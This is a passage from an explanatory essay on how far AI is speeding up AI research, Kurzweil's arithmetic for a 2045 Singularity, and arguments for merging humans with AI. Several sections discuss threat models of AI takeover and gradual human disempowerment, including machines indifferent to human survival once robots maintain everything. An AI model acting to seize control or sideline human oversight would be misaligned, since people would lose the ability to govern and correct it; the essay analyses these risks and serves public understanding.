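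Two models produced opposite results. In the one based on raw computing power, the price of computing fell steeply relative to wages, companies bought far more of it per employee, and σ came out at 2.58. That value means computing power and research labor are strong substitutes, so many AI researchers could keep making progress on existing chips.

The other model uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models have grown so quickly that the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. An intelligence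 explosion without more chips could then happen only if ideas became easier to find as the technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio taken from a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments, which is the quantity the second model is about. The ratio may also be far off. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments.

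The first result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold between substitutes and complements. The models differ on how well small experiments predict results at full scale, which can't be determined from spending records. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

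### How much faster do the companies work?

Anthropic has published some of the most dramatic figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share above 90% for September. Anthropic also had its own models rate how much of its research and development AI carried out while people gave only broad direction. By that estimate, the share was 1% in March and 26% in August.

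These numbers measure who does the work, which is a poor guide to how much faster it gets done. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explained in a July note why a jump in code output can exaggerate the gain. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job. It may also help people most with code they would not otherwise have bothered to write, which might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Some researchers may write more code simply because they enjoy working with AI.

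Surveys of productivity have their own problems. Technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, much less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic judged that its overall progress had sped up by "well short of" two times. That can be compatible with its staff's estimate, because research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't supply. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed.

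Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputes that conversion. Its author guesses that a roughly fivefold speedup in labour would be enough to double the pace of progress, and METR guesses in its July note that 3.5 times would be enough. If either is roughly right, a true fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, which the company denies. More likely, its staff overestimated how much Claude helped them.

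Judgements about safety have rested on similarly slight evidence. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of the scale on most available tests.

OpenAI has been more open about how often its agents fail. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the running time of its coding agents at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how many tasks the agents finish on their own:

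| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

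OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, but this rough estimate falls within the range of METR's survey and far below Anthropic's fourfold figure.

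People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that the teams working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all of their key insights. Other staff complained that agents lack "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas deserve attention. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

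### Has progress itself become faster?

If AI were speeding up research substantially, models should eventually improve faster. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own trend, measured from late 2024, is 14 points a year. The difference is modest, and the two series cover different periods.

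Anthropic's data show a sharper acceleration, but its size depends on which model marks the start of the new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) discusses the company's estimates for the period around Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model from April 2026. If the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second estimate depends heavily on a single jump between two models released two months apart.

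OpenAI has also disclosed how well its models predict unseen text, a measure that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the best guide to progress. The curve of improvement became much steeper in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but points out that the measure barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models improved a great deal in that time through other kinds of training, so the curve captures only part of AI progress.

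Google DeepMind reached the most sceptical conclusion, reporting in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

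But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. He could be right even if the index has kept to its old trend, because ideas tend to get harder to find and AI assistance may be preventing a slowdown. An outside observer can't tell whether AI is doing this or making little difference.

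### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could only put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, because the model was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR then built harder tasks. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives public models a horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

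The length of the tasks AI can complete used to double about every seven months. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from a similarly fast recent trend that AI would complete several-month projects by mid-2028. Many AI research projects take that long or less.

Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents finished slightly less than half of their two-to-four-hour assignments in October 2026, so their horizon in daily use was roughly three hours or less, about a ninth of METR's longest horizon. Naam also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or well-known forecasts implied.

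Part of the gap comes from what each organisation counts. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. OpenAI's researchers hand over work that depends on unwritten knowledge about the company's systems, and its figures count a success only if the agent needed no help. OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement. In October the agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had at two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that level of reliability, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started to hand over easier work.

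### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

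Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some participants attributed the divide to experience, since company staff had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Others pointed to incentives, since companies gain from making bold promises to investors and academics risk ridicule if they talk about an intelligence explosion. The strongest believers in rapid progress may also be the ones who leave universities for the companies.

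The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the progress described above. One researcher proposed a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone and thought it might be five doublings away, but METR's latest figure is already 27 hours.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the first to be harder to automate. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's staff still find their agents weak at judging ideas. But in an Anthropic test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

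Forecasts of what comes next differ by decades. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in it now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow things down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reported much later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests,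 in 2047.

Part of the gap comes from timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before the models and company reports of the autumn. The AI Futures Project also forecast later dates at that time. Until November, even the author with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance that such a researcher would arrive before 2029.

The definitions explain at most part of the gap between the forecasts. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every desk job, so it could well come first. But the project's second forecast covers virtually all tasks and sets the standard at the level of top experts. That makes it about as demanding as the panel's milestone, yet its forecast date is about two decades earlier.

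The main disagreement is probably about the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project bases its new dates mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and it expects automated researchers to make the remaining abilities achievable soon afterwards. Someone who expects experiments, data or slow real-world feedback to hold AI back has no reason to think that law, management and medicine will follow so quickly. The project's forecast depends heavily on the speed-up inside AI companies, which Cunningham and colleagues found hardest to measure.

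These dates determine how much time anyone hoping to merge with AI has before it surpasses people. Developers of brain implants would have more than twenty years by the panel's median dates, but might have little more than a year by the AI Futures Project's.

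## How did Kurzweil arrive at a billionfold rise in effective intelligence?

The forecasts above rest on how well AI systems perform. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, rests on the price of computing.

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". In an interview for WNYC Studios he instead counted people and machines together, saying that people would by then have "multiplied the overall intelligence of the human/machine civilization a billionfold". Neither figure describes what one person would gain. When he speaks of our "effective intelligence", he credits people with the machines' share.

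### The arithmetic behind 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil first estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from small parts of the nervous system that engineers have tried to imitate. Hans Moravec, for example, estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in a human retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that piece of retina, which suggests roughly 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum suggests 10^15. Kurzweil uses 10^16 to be cautious, and says that copying a particular person's mind might take 10^19.

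The rest is multiplication:

1. Ten billion people at 10^16 calculations per second each make 10^26 for the human race.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second.
3. The world will spend at least $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, so one year's purchases will supply 10^35.
4. Dividing 10^35 by 10^26 gives a billion.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that this compares one year's production of computers with the existing stock of brains. The error has little effect on the result. If production doubles every year, all the machines built in earlier years add up to no more than the latest year's output, so counting them would at most double the result.

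The choice of date is a more serious problem, because 2045 depends on Kurzweil's judgement about how large a change has to be to count as the Singularity. On his figures, a single year's production of computing power would already match the whole human race in the early 2030s. He doesn't count that as the Singularity because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough, but AI Impacts finds it unclear why it wouldn't. Kurzweil notes that if his estimate for the brain were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would slip by only about eight years. By the same reckoning, anyone who thinks a millionfold gain is profound enough should expect the Singularity around 2037.

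### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives the price of computing in the 2040s from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Information technologies improve exponentially, he argues, because each generation helps engineers to build the next. An appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns this into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to W, and that new knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. Together these give

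dW/dt = c × W

where c is a constant, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. He then adds that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially:

dW/dt = c × e^(kt) × W

Here k is the growth rate of those resources and t is time. The solution is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil reports that computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of the century, and every year by 2005.

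This loop has the same general form as the growth model that economists use for AI research. In that model's terms, Kurzweil assumes in his first equation that λ equals β. He considers this cautious, since innovations often multiply one another's effects, but his equations have no term for ideas getting harder to find. The semiconductor industry kept up its pace by spending far more on labour and capital, which suggests that much of its progress came from growing resources.

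A common objection is that exponential growth always stops, as it did for the rabbits that overran Australia. Kurzweil replies that each method of computing reaches its limit, but another has always taken over. Electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The physical limits are also remote, since a computer weighing about a kilogram could in principle perform 10^42 calculations per second. This is a good answer to the claim that growth will end soon, but it does little to show how fast growth will be, and the date depends on that speed.

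Kurzweil also doesn't think that slow human minds will limit progress. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes a passage in which he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom one year would be like a millennium. But they would still have to wait a year for the results of a year-long clinical trial.

### Has computing kept to the curve?

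In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that the computing power a dollar buys rose about 11,200-fold after inflation between 2005 and 2023. That equals one doubling every sixteen months, whereas the yearly doubling he described in 2005 would have produced a gain of about 260,000-fold.

The shape of the curve has changed too. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the trend is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on such a graph means ordinary exponential growth, whereas a double exponential would bend upwards.

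In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil puts the latest level at half a trillion calculations per second for a dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. The table compares the results of the formula in his 2005 appendix with a projection that starts at that level and continues the recent rate of improvement.

| Year | $1,000 buys, 2005 formula | $1 trillion buys, in multiples of all human brains | $1,000 buys, recent pace | $1 trillion buys, in multiples of all human brains |
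|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^16 | 0.1 | 5 × 10^14 | 0.005 |
| 2032 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 150 | 5 × 10^16 | 0.5 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24 million | 5 × 10^19 | 460 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 3,700 |

Even the formula reaches a billion about four years later than Kurzweil predicted. At the recent pace, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 calculations per second until about 2073. That pace comes from Kurzweil's own price figures, which use the best machine available at each date, so they are unlikely to understate progress.

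If better software cut the computation needed for the same work by about half each year until 2045, the combined gains from software and hardware would make up the shortfall. Algorithmic efficiency has recently improved faster, roughly threefold a year according to the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use. But two more decades of such gains is a large assumption, and the argument would no longer rest on the long, smooth record of computer prices that made it persuasive.

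### From a billionfold to a millionfold

In recent years Kurzweil has usually promised a millionfold expansion, which he now describes as happening to each person's mind. He considers the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to be the seat of abstract thought. He expects that in the late 2030s, nanobots in the brain's capillaries will connect the top layers of the neocortex by radio to simulated neurons in distant data centres, much as a phone connects to the cloud. A person would gain more layers of cortex than the skull can hold, and could form more abstract ideas with them. Kurzweil writes that by the time this link exists, the machine part of the mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and that by 2045 the gain will be "many millions-fold".

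If ten billion people equally shared the 10^35 calculations per second that Kurzweil forecast for 2045, each would have 10^25, still a billion times one brain's rate. The millionfold gain therefore can't be one person's share of the billionfold total. Giving everybody a millionfold gain would require only 10^32, a thousandth of the forecast. Either he has lowered his forecast, or he no longer assigns most of the machines' computation to human minds.

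The smaller figure, a millionfold gain, is easier to defend, at least for one person. If hardware keeps improving at its recent pace, enough for one person would cost a little over $200,000 in 2045. Buying it for ten billion people would cost about $2 quadrillion, roughly twenty times the world's current annual economic output.

### Calculations and intelligence

One of Kurzweil's own examples shows why calculations per second don't measure intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he calculates that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state about 10^42 times a second. On a raw count, that is far more computation than all human brains perform, but it isn't organised in a way that does anything useful.

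Kurzweil accepts that hardware is needed but not enough, and in 2005 he expected the software to come from studying the brain. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and he considered the mid-2020s a conservative estimate for effective models of the whole brain. AI Impacts objects that he never showed that software would keep pace with hardware. He was largely right that the software would arrive, but it didn't come from models of the whole brain, which scientists still lack. Engineers instead produced very capable AI by training large neural networks on text and other data.

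That success doesn't mean that computation converts into intelligence at a fixed rate. On the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, a billionfold increase in training compute would add about 135 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equal to nearly ten years of progress at the recent rate. That relation may well not hold over so large a range, and 135 points might be enough for superintelligence. But few people would describe ten years of progress as a billionfold rise in intelligence.

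### Whose calculations are they?

To infer a rise in human intelligence from the growth of machines' computing power, Kurzweil has to explain why a machine's computation should count as its user's own. For example, a farmer who checks tomorrow's weather on a phone gets the result of an immense supercomputer calculation and learns that it will rain, but becomes no better at meteorology.

His latest answer appeared in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026). He said that people created AI, that it did not come from Mars, and that it is "a way of us expanding who we are". In 2005 he had similarly defined humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations. Like his claim that future machines will be human, this argument makes the intelligence ours only in the sense that the Moon landing was ours. It can't show that any particular person thinks better.

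The cloud-connected cortex gives him a much stronger answer. Both halves of a brain count as parts of one mind because they constantly exchange signals and build on each other's results. If simulated neurons took part in someone's thinking in the same way, it would be arbitrary to leave them out merely because they ran on silicon. (Philosophers disagree about whether the enlarged mind would still be the same person.)

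But on this view, how much of the machine's computation counts depends on how closely the brain and the machine work together, and Kurzweil's calculation leaves this out. His result would be a billion whether the link carried whole trains of thought or a single yes or no. If only one in a billion of the machine's calculations counted as a person's own, adding a billion times the brain's computing power would only double that person's effective intelligence.

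### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's admirers often point to his past forecasts. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a newsletter post by his associate Peter Diamandis, credits him with 86% accuracy. Kurzweil scored the forecasts himself, so he also decided which ones were close enough to count as correct.

Several of the dates in Kurzweil's 2005 essay have now passed. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020, but by his own later figures it bought only a twentieth as much in 2023. He was badly wrong about biotechnology, which he thought would peak in the 2010s, when medicine would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing.

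His most impressive forecast, made in 1999, was that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges try to tell a computer from a person by exchanging text with both. In a 2018 survey that Kurzweil cites, experts still expected human-level machine intelligence only around 2060. After the progress of 2026, his date looks cautious, if anything.

Kurzweil's predictions have thus been more reliable about computers than about brains and bodies. A cloud-connected cortex would depend on both, and the biological part needs the most progress. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to link brains to computers with inhaled nanoparticles. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company is still doing preclinical work, including experiments on mice.

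## Why would merging with machines save humans from obsolescence?

Kurzweil presents merger mainly as a gain. Other advocates present it as a rescue, and their argument has five premises:

1. AI will far surpass unaided humans. If it levels off near human ability, or if governments hold it there, people need no rescue.
2. Humans who stay as they are will then lose their work, their influence or their lives. If most of them would live well anyway, merging is an optional improvement, like laser eye surgery.
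3. A merger can raise human ability enough to prevent those losses. If the gain is real but too small, merged people will become obsolete only slightly later than everyone else.
4. The merged being is still one of us. If it isn't, the procedure produces a successor to humanity, and engineers could build one of those without involving anybody's brain.
5. Merger is achievable in time and better than the alternatives. If it arrives long after superintelligence, it may come too late to help. If slowing AI down or sharing out its profits would work as well, few people should want the surgery.

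The conclusion that people must merge with machines requires all five premises. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would have to give all five together a chance of about 17%. The premises are also in tension, because the further AI gets ahead, the more a merger has to achieve.

### Altman's two species

The best-known version comes from the head of OpenAI. Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, predicted that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. People and superhuman AI would then be like two species that both wanted to dominate the planet. Only one could have its wish, so they would come into conflict. Everyone should therefore want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he guessed, people would serve as the "biological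 bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.)

Altman assumes that AI would want to dominate. Animals compete for territory because evolution favoured those that did, but an AI system's goals come from its training, and a system could outdo everyone at mathematics without having any goal of ruling. His worry could still be justified without that assumption, though. Chalmers pointed out that if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence, people couldn't expect to survive in the long run. By this argument, the danger depends on what the machines value as well as on how much more capable they are than people. Whether merging with them would change their values is a separate question.

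Altman defined merging very loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it had already begun, because phones controlled what people did, social media feeds how they felt and search engines what they thought. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist himself. These are odd examples in favour of merging, since they describe people losing control to machines.

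Altman also had a far more extreme kind of merge in mind. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile commentary, quotes a 2016 interview in which he said that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", and that he would love to upload his brain to the cloud. The commentary calls this a plan for human extinction, because digital people would belong to a different species. That objection barely applies to a person with an AI assistant. Most people dread extinction because it would kill everyone, but an uploaded person might still be alive, so even uploading might not be the kind of extinction they dread.

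Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, raises the more practical objection that the rich would own the computers and keep everyone else out. Torres offers little evidence that access would stay so restricted, and mobile phones were also a luxury before they became common. But if only a few people could merge, the rest would still be obsolete, surpassed by enhanced humans as well as machines.

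### What Musk, Kurzweil and Chalmers want from a merger

Elon Musk, who founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016, has long called for a "symbiosis" between people and AI. When Neuralink presented its technology in 2019, he said that even benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough connection to the brain would let them go along for the ride. He thinks speech and typing are too slow. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave humans "like pet Labradors".

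Musk thus sets a higher standard for success than Altman did in 2017. A happy family and its Labrador are one team whose members care about each other, even though the dog has no say in where they live.

Kurzweil argues that people already extend their minds with phones and computers, so linking the cortex to the cloud would continue an old habit. The 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a similar case using the example of writing. Before writing, people could hardly keep track of a long chain of reasoning. Writing, which required no surgery, let them look at their thoughts on a page and think new ones.

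Writing deeply changed human thought, but it still needed a writer, whereas an AI system may be able to do its user's job alone. The essay is therefore more cautious than Kurzweil. It argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with AI, but concedes that nobody knows whether it will be enough. Kurzweil can more easily conclude that merging would work, because he counts the machines' thinking as human.

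Chalmers sets the most demanding standard for merging. Of his four futures, he considers extinction obviously undesirable, and he expects many people to dislike isolation because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. He argues that living as inferiors might prove unworkable, since the machines would almost certainly function enormously faster than people, and that it would threaten to make human lives much less significant. That leaves integration, which would let people meet the machines as peers. Friendship with a chatbot might meet Altman's 2017 standard for merging, but it would fall far short of Chalmers's.

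Chalmers judges the options by human self-interest. He finds it less clear whether enhancing humans would be morally better than creating an objectively better species.

### Altman and Musk in 2026

Altman still supports the technology. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". But Altman's public argument has changed. In May, as Torres reports, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that augment people, not entities that replace them. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that in early November he said people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress.

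On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much more capable than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In 2017 Altman thought that people would have to merge with AI because its rise probably couldn't be stopped. His new proposal would instead limit how far AI surpasses people, and if it worked, merging would no longer be the only way for humans to stay in charge.

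The proposal still leaves a role for merging. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that the limits could rise over time "as human capabilities grow". Enhancing people would then be a reason to permit more capable machines. Altman doesn't say in the post whether those capabilities would grow through implants, better education or ordinary use of AI.

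Such limits are also far from certain to hold. Constantin notes that the plan does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Hyperdimensional essay had already argued that, because anyone can copy software at almost no cost, governments would have to police it by force around the world or put every data centre under international control.

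Musk has kept closer to his original position. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he claimed Neuralink could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities". His own forecasts leave little time for that. TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* reports that in February 2025 he expected AI to become smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030, and put the chance that it would annihilate humanity at 20%.

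### Three kinds of obsolescence

"Obsolescence" covers several different losses, and people could suffer one without the others. Musk's Labrador, for example, has lost its influence but is still alive and fed.

Economic obsolescence means nobody needs human work. Political obsolescence means nobody needs human decisions, so laws, budgets and wars can go ahead without people's judgement or consent. Existential obsolescence means civilisation could carry on without any people. Economic and political obsolescence can occur separately. A pensioner may do no paid work and still vote, while medieval serfs had almost no say even though their lords depended on their labour.

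Existential obsolescence would remove a protection for humans, though it would not itself kill them. If everyone vanished tomorrow, power stations would soon fail and data centres would stop, so even a superintelligence that cared only about its own operation would have a reason to keep some people alive. That reason disappears once robots can mine, build and repair everything the machines need. Human survival would then depend on what the machines value and whether anyone can control them.

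### Would people still have work?

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that better workers will leave worse ones with nothing to do. Suppose that in one hour an AI system on a rented computer can write 100 reports or teach 10 lessons, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson.

| | Reports in an hour | Lessons in an hour | Reports given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
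| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI system is better than the person at both teaching lessons and writing reports. But it could write ten reports in the time it takes to teach a lesson, while the person could write only one in the time they take. If the person takes over a lesson, the system can use the six minutes it saves to write ten more reports. The person writes one fewer, so the number of lessons stays the same and the total number of reports rises by nine. The person has what economists call a comparative advantage in teaching, and both sides gain if they exchange each lesson for between one and ten reports. As long as computers are scarce, the person has something useful to do.

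Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that this work will pay enough to live on. If the computer rents for $2 an hour, an hour-long AI lesson costs 20 cents, and no one who is happy with an AI teacher will pay the person more than that. Teaching is still the better choice, since writing reports would bring in only two cents an hour, but 20 cents an hour isn't enough to live on. If strong demand pushed the rent up to $200 an hour, the person could earn up to $20 an hour.

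Wages would therefore depend on how scarce computing remained, and AI companies are spending heavily to make it plentiful. Cheap AI would also lower the price of many goods, so a small wage would buy more. But food and housing need land and energy, and data centres compete for both. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling after the lorry arrived, but most cost more to feed than their work was worth.

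The example also assumes that a person's work simply adds to the machine's. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only its author's views, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than rival firms whose staff use AI. If people only slow such a company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to step aside. Suppose machines negotiate a contract in three seconds and a lawyer takes a day to approve it. The delay may cost the company more than the review is worth, even if the lawyer works for free.

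Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them. In a February 2026 interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, Altman predicted that AI would make big categories of jobs obsolete and barely affect others. He said that the price of AI-generated art had fallen to zero while the price of human-made graphic art had kept rising. An AI system can't undercut a portrait painter if the customer is paying for a person's work. But customers need incomes too, and a whole population probably couldn't live by selling one another handmade things.

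### Would people still have power?

Even a good wage wouldn't guarantee political power. Comparative advantage concerns the gains from trade, and people can trade profitably with someone who makes all the rules.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling or plotting to take over. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions can keep running but have less reason to respond to people.

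The losses could reinforce one another. A company that earns its money from automated production can lobby for rules that favour more automation, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less to fear from a strike. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't be enough to prevent it, since competition would still push owners to automate.

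Some of the handovers would be deliberate, and each might be sensible on its own. The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. It is hard to object to that if an AI system makes fewer fatal mistakes than a surgeon. In November Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. The two positions are compatible, but if a society makes the safer choice in every case, people may have few important decisions left.

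Altman and Brockman also oppose a gradual handover. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman said that to prevent one, companies would have to account for competitive pressure and for both accidental and intentional transfers of control.

People might resist the pressure identified in this argument. Retired people do little paid work but have considerable influence in many democracies, because their rights to vote and own property don't depend on whether anyone needs their labour. They also live among workers who expect to grow old, under governments that still depend on their citizens. Nobody knows whether those rights would last if almost nobody's labour were needed.

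Oil states offer a partial comparison. Several governments that rely on oil revenue give their citizens generous benefits but little say in how they are governed. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that people are more likely to keep their political rights if strong institutions are in place before their labour loses its value.

Merging would restore people's bargaining power only if merged people could do something that machines couldn't do as well alone. The company in *The Silent Consensus* outperforms even people who use AI in their work. On that assumption, merging wouldn't help if it only gave people better assistance.

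### Living well while surpassed

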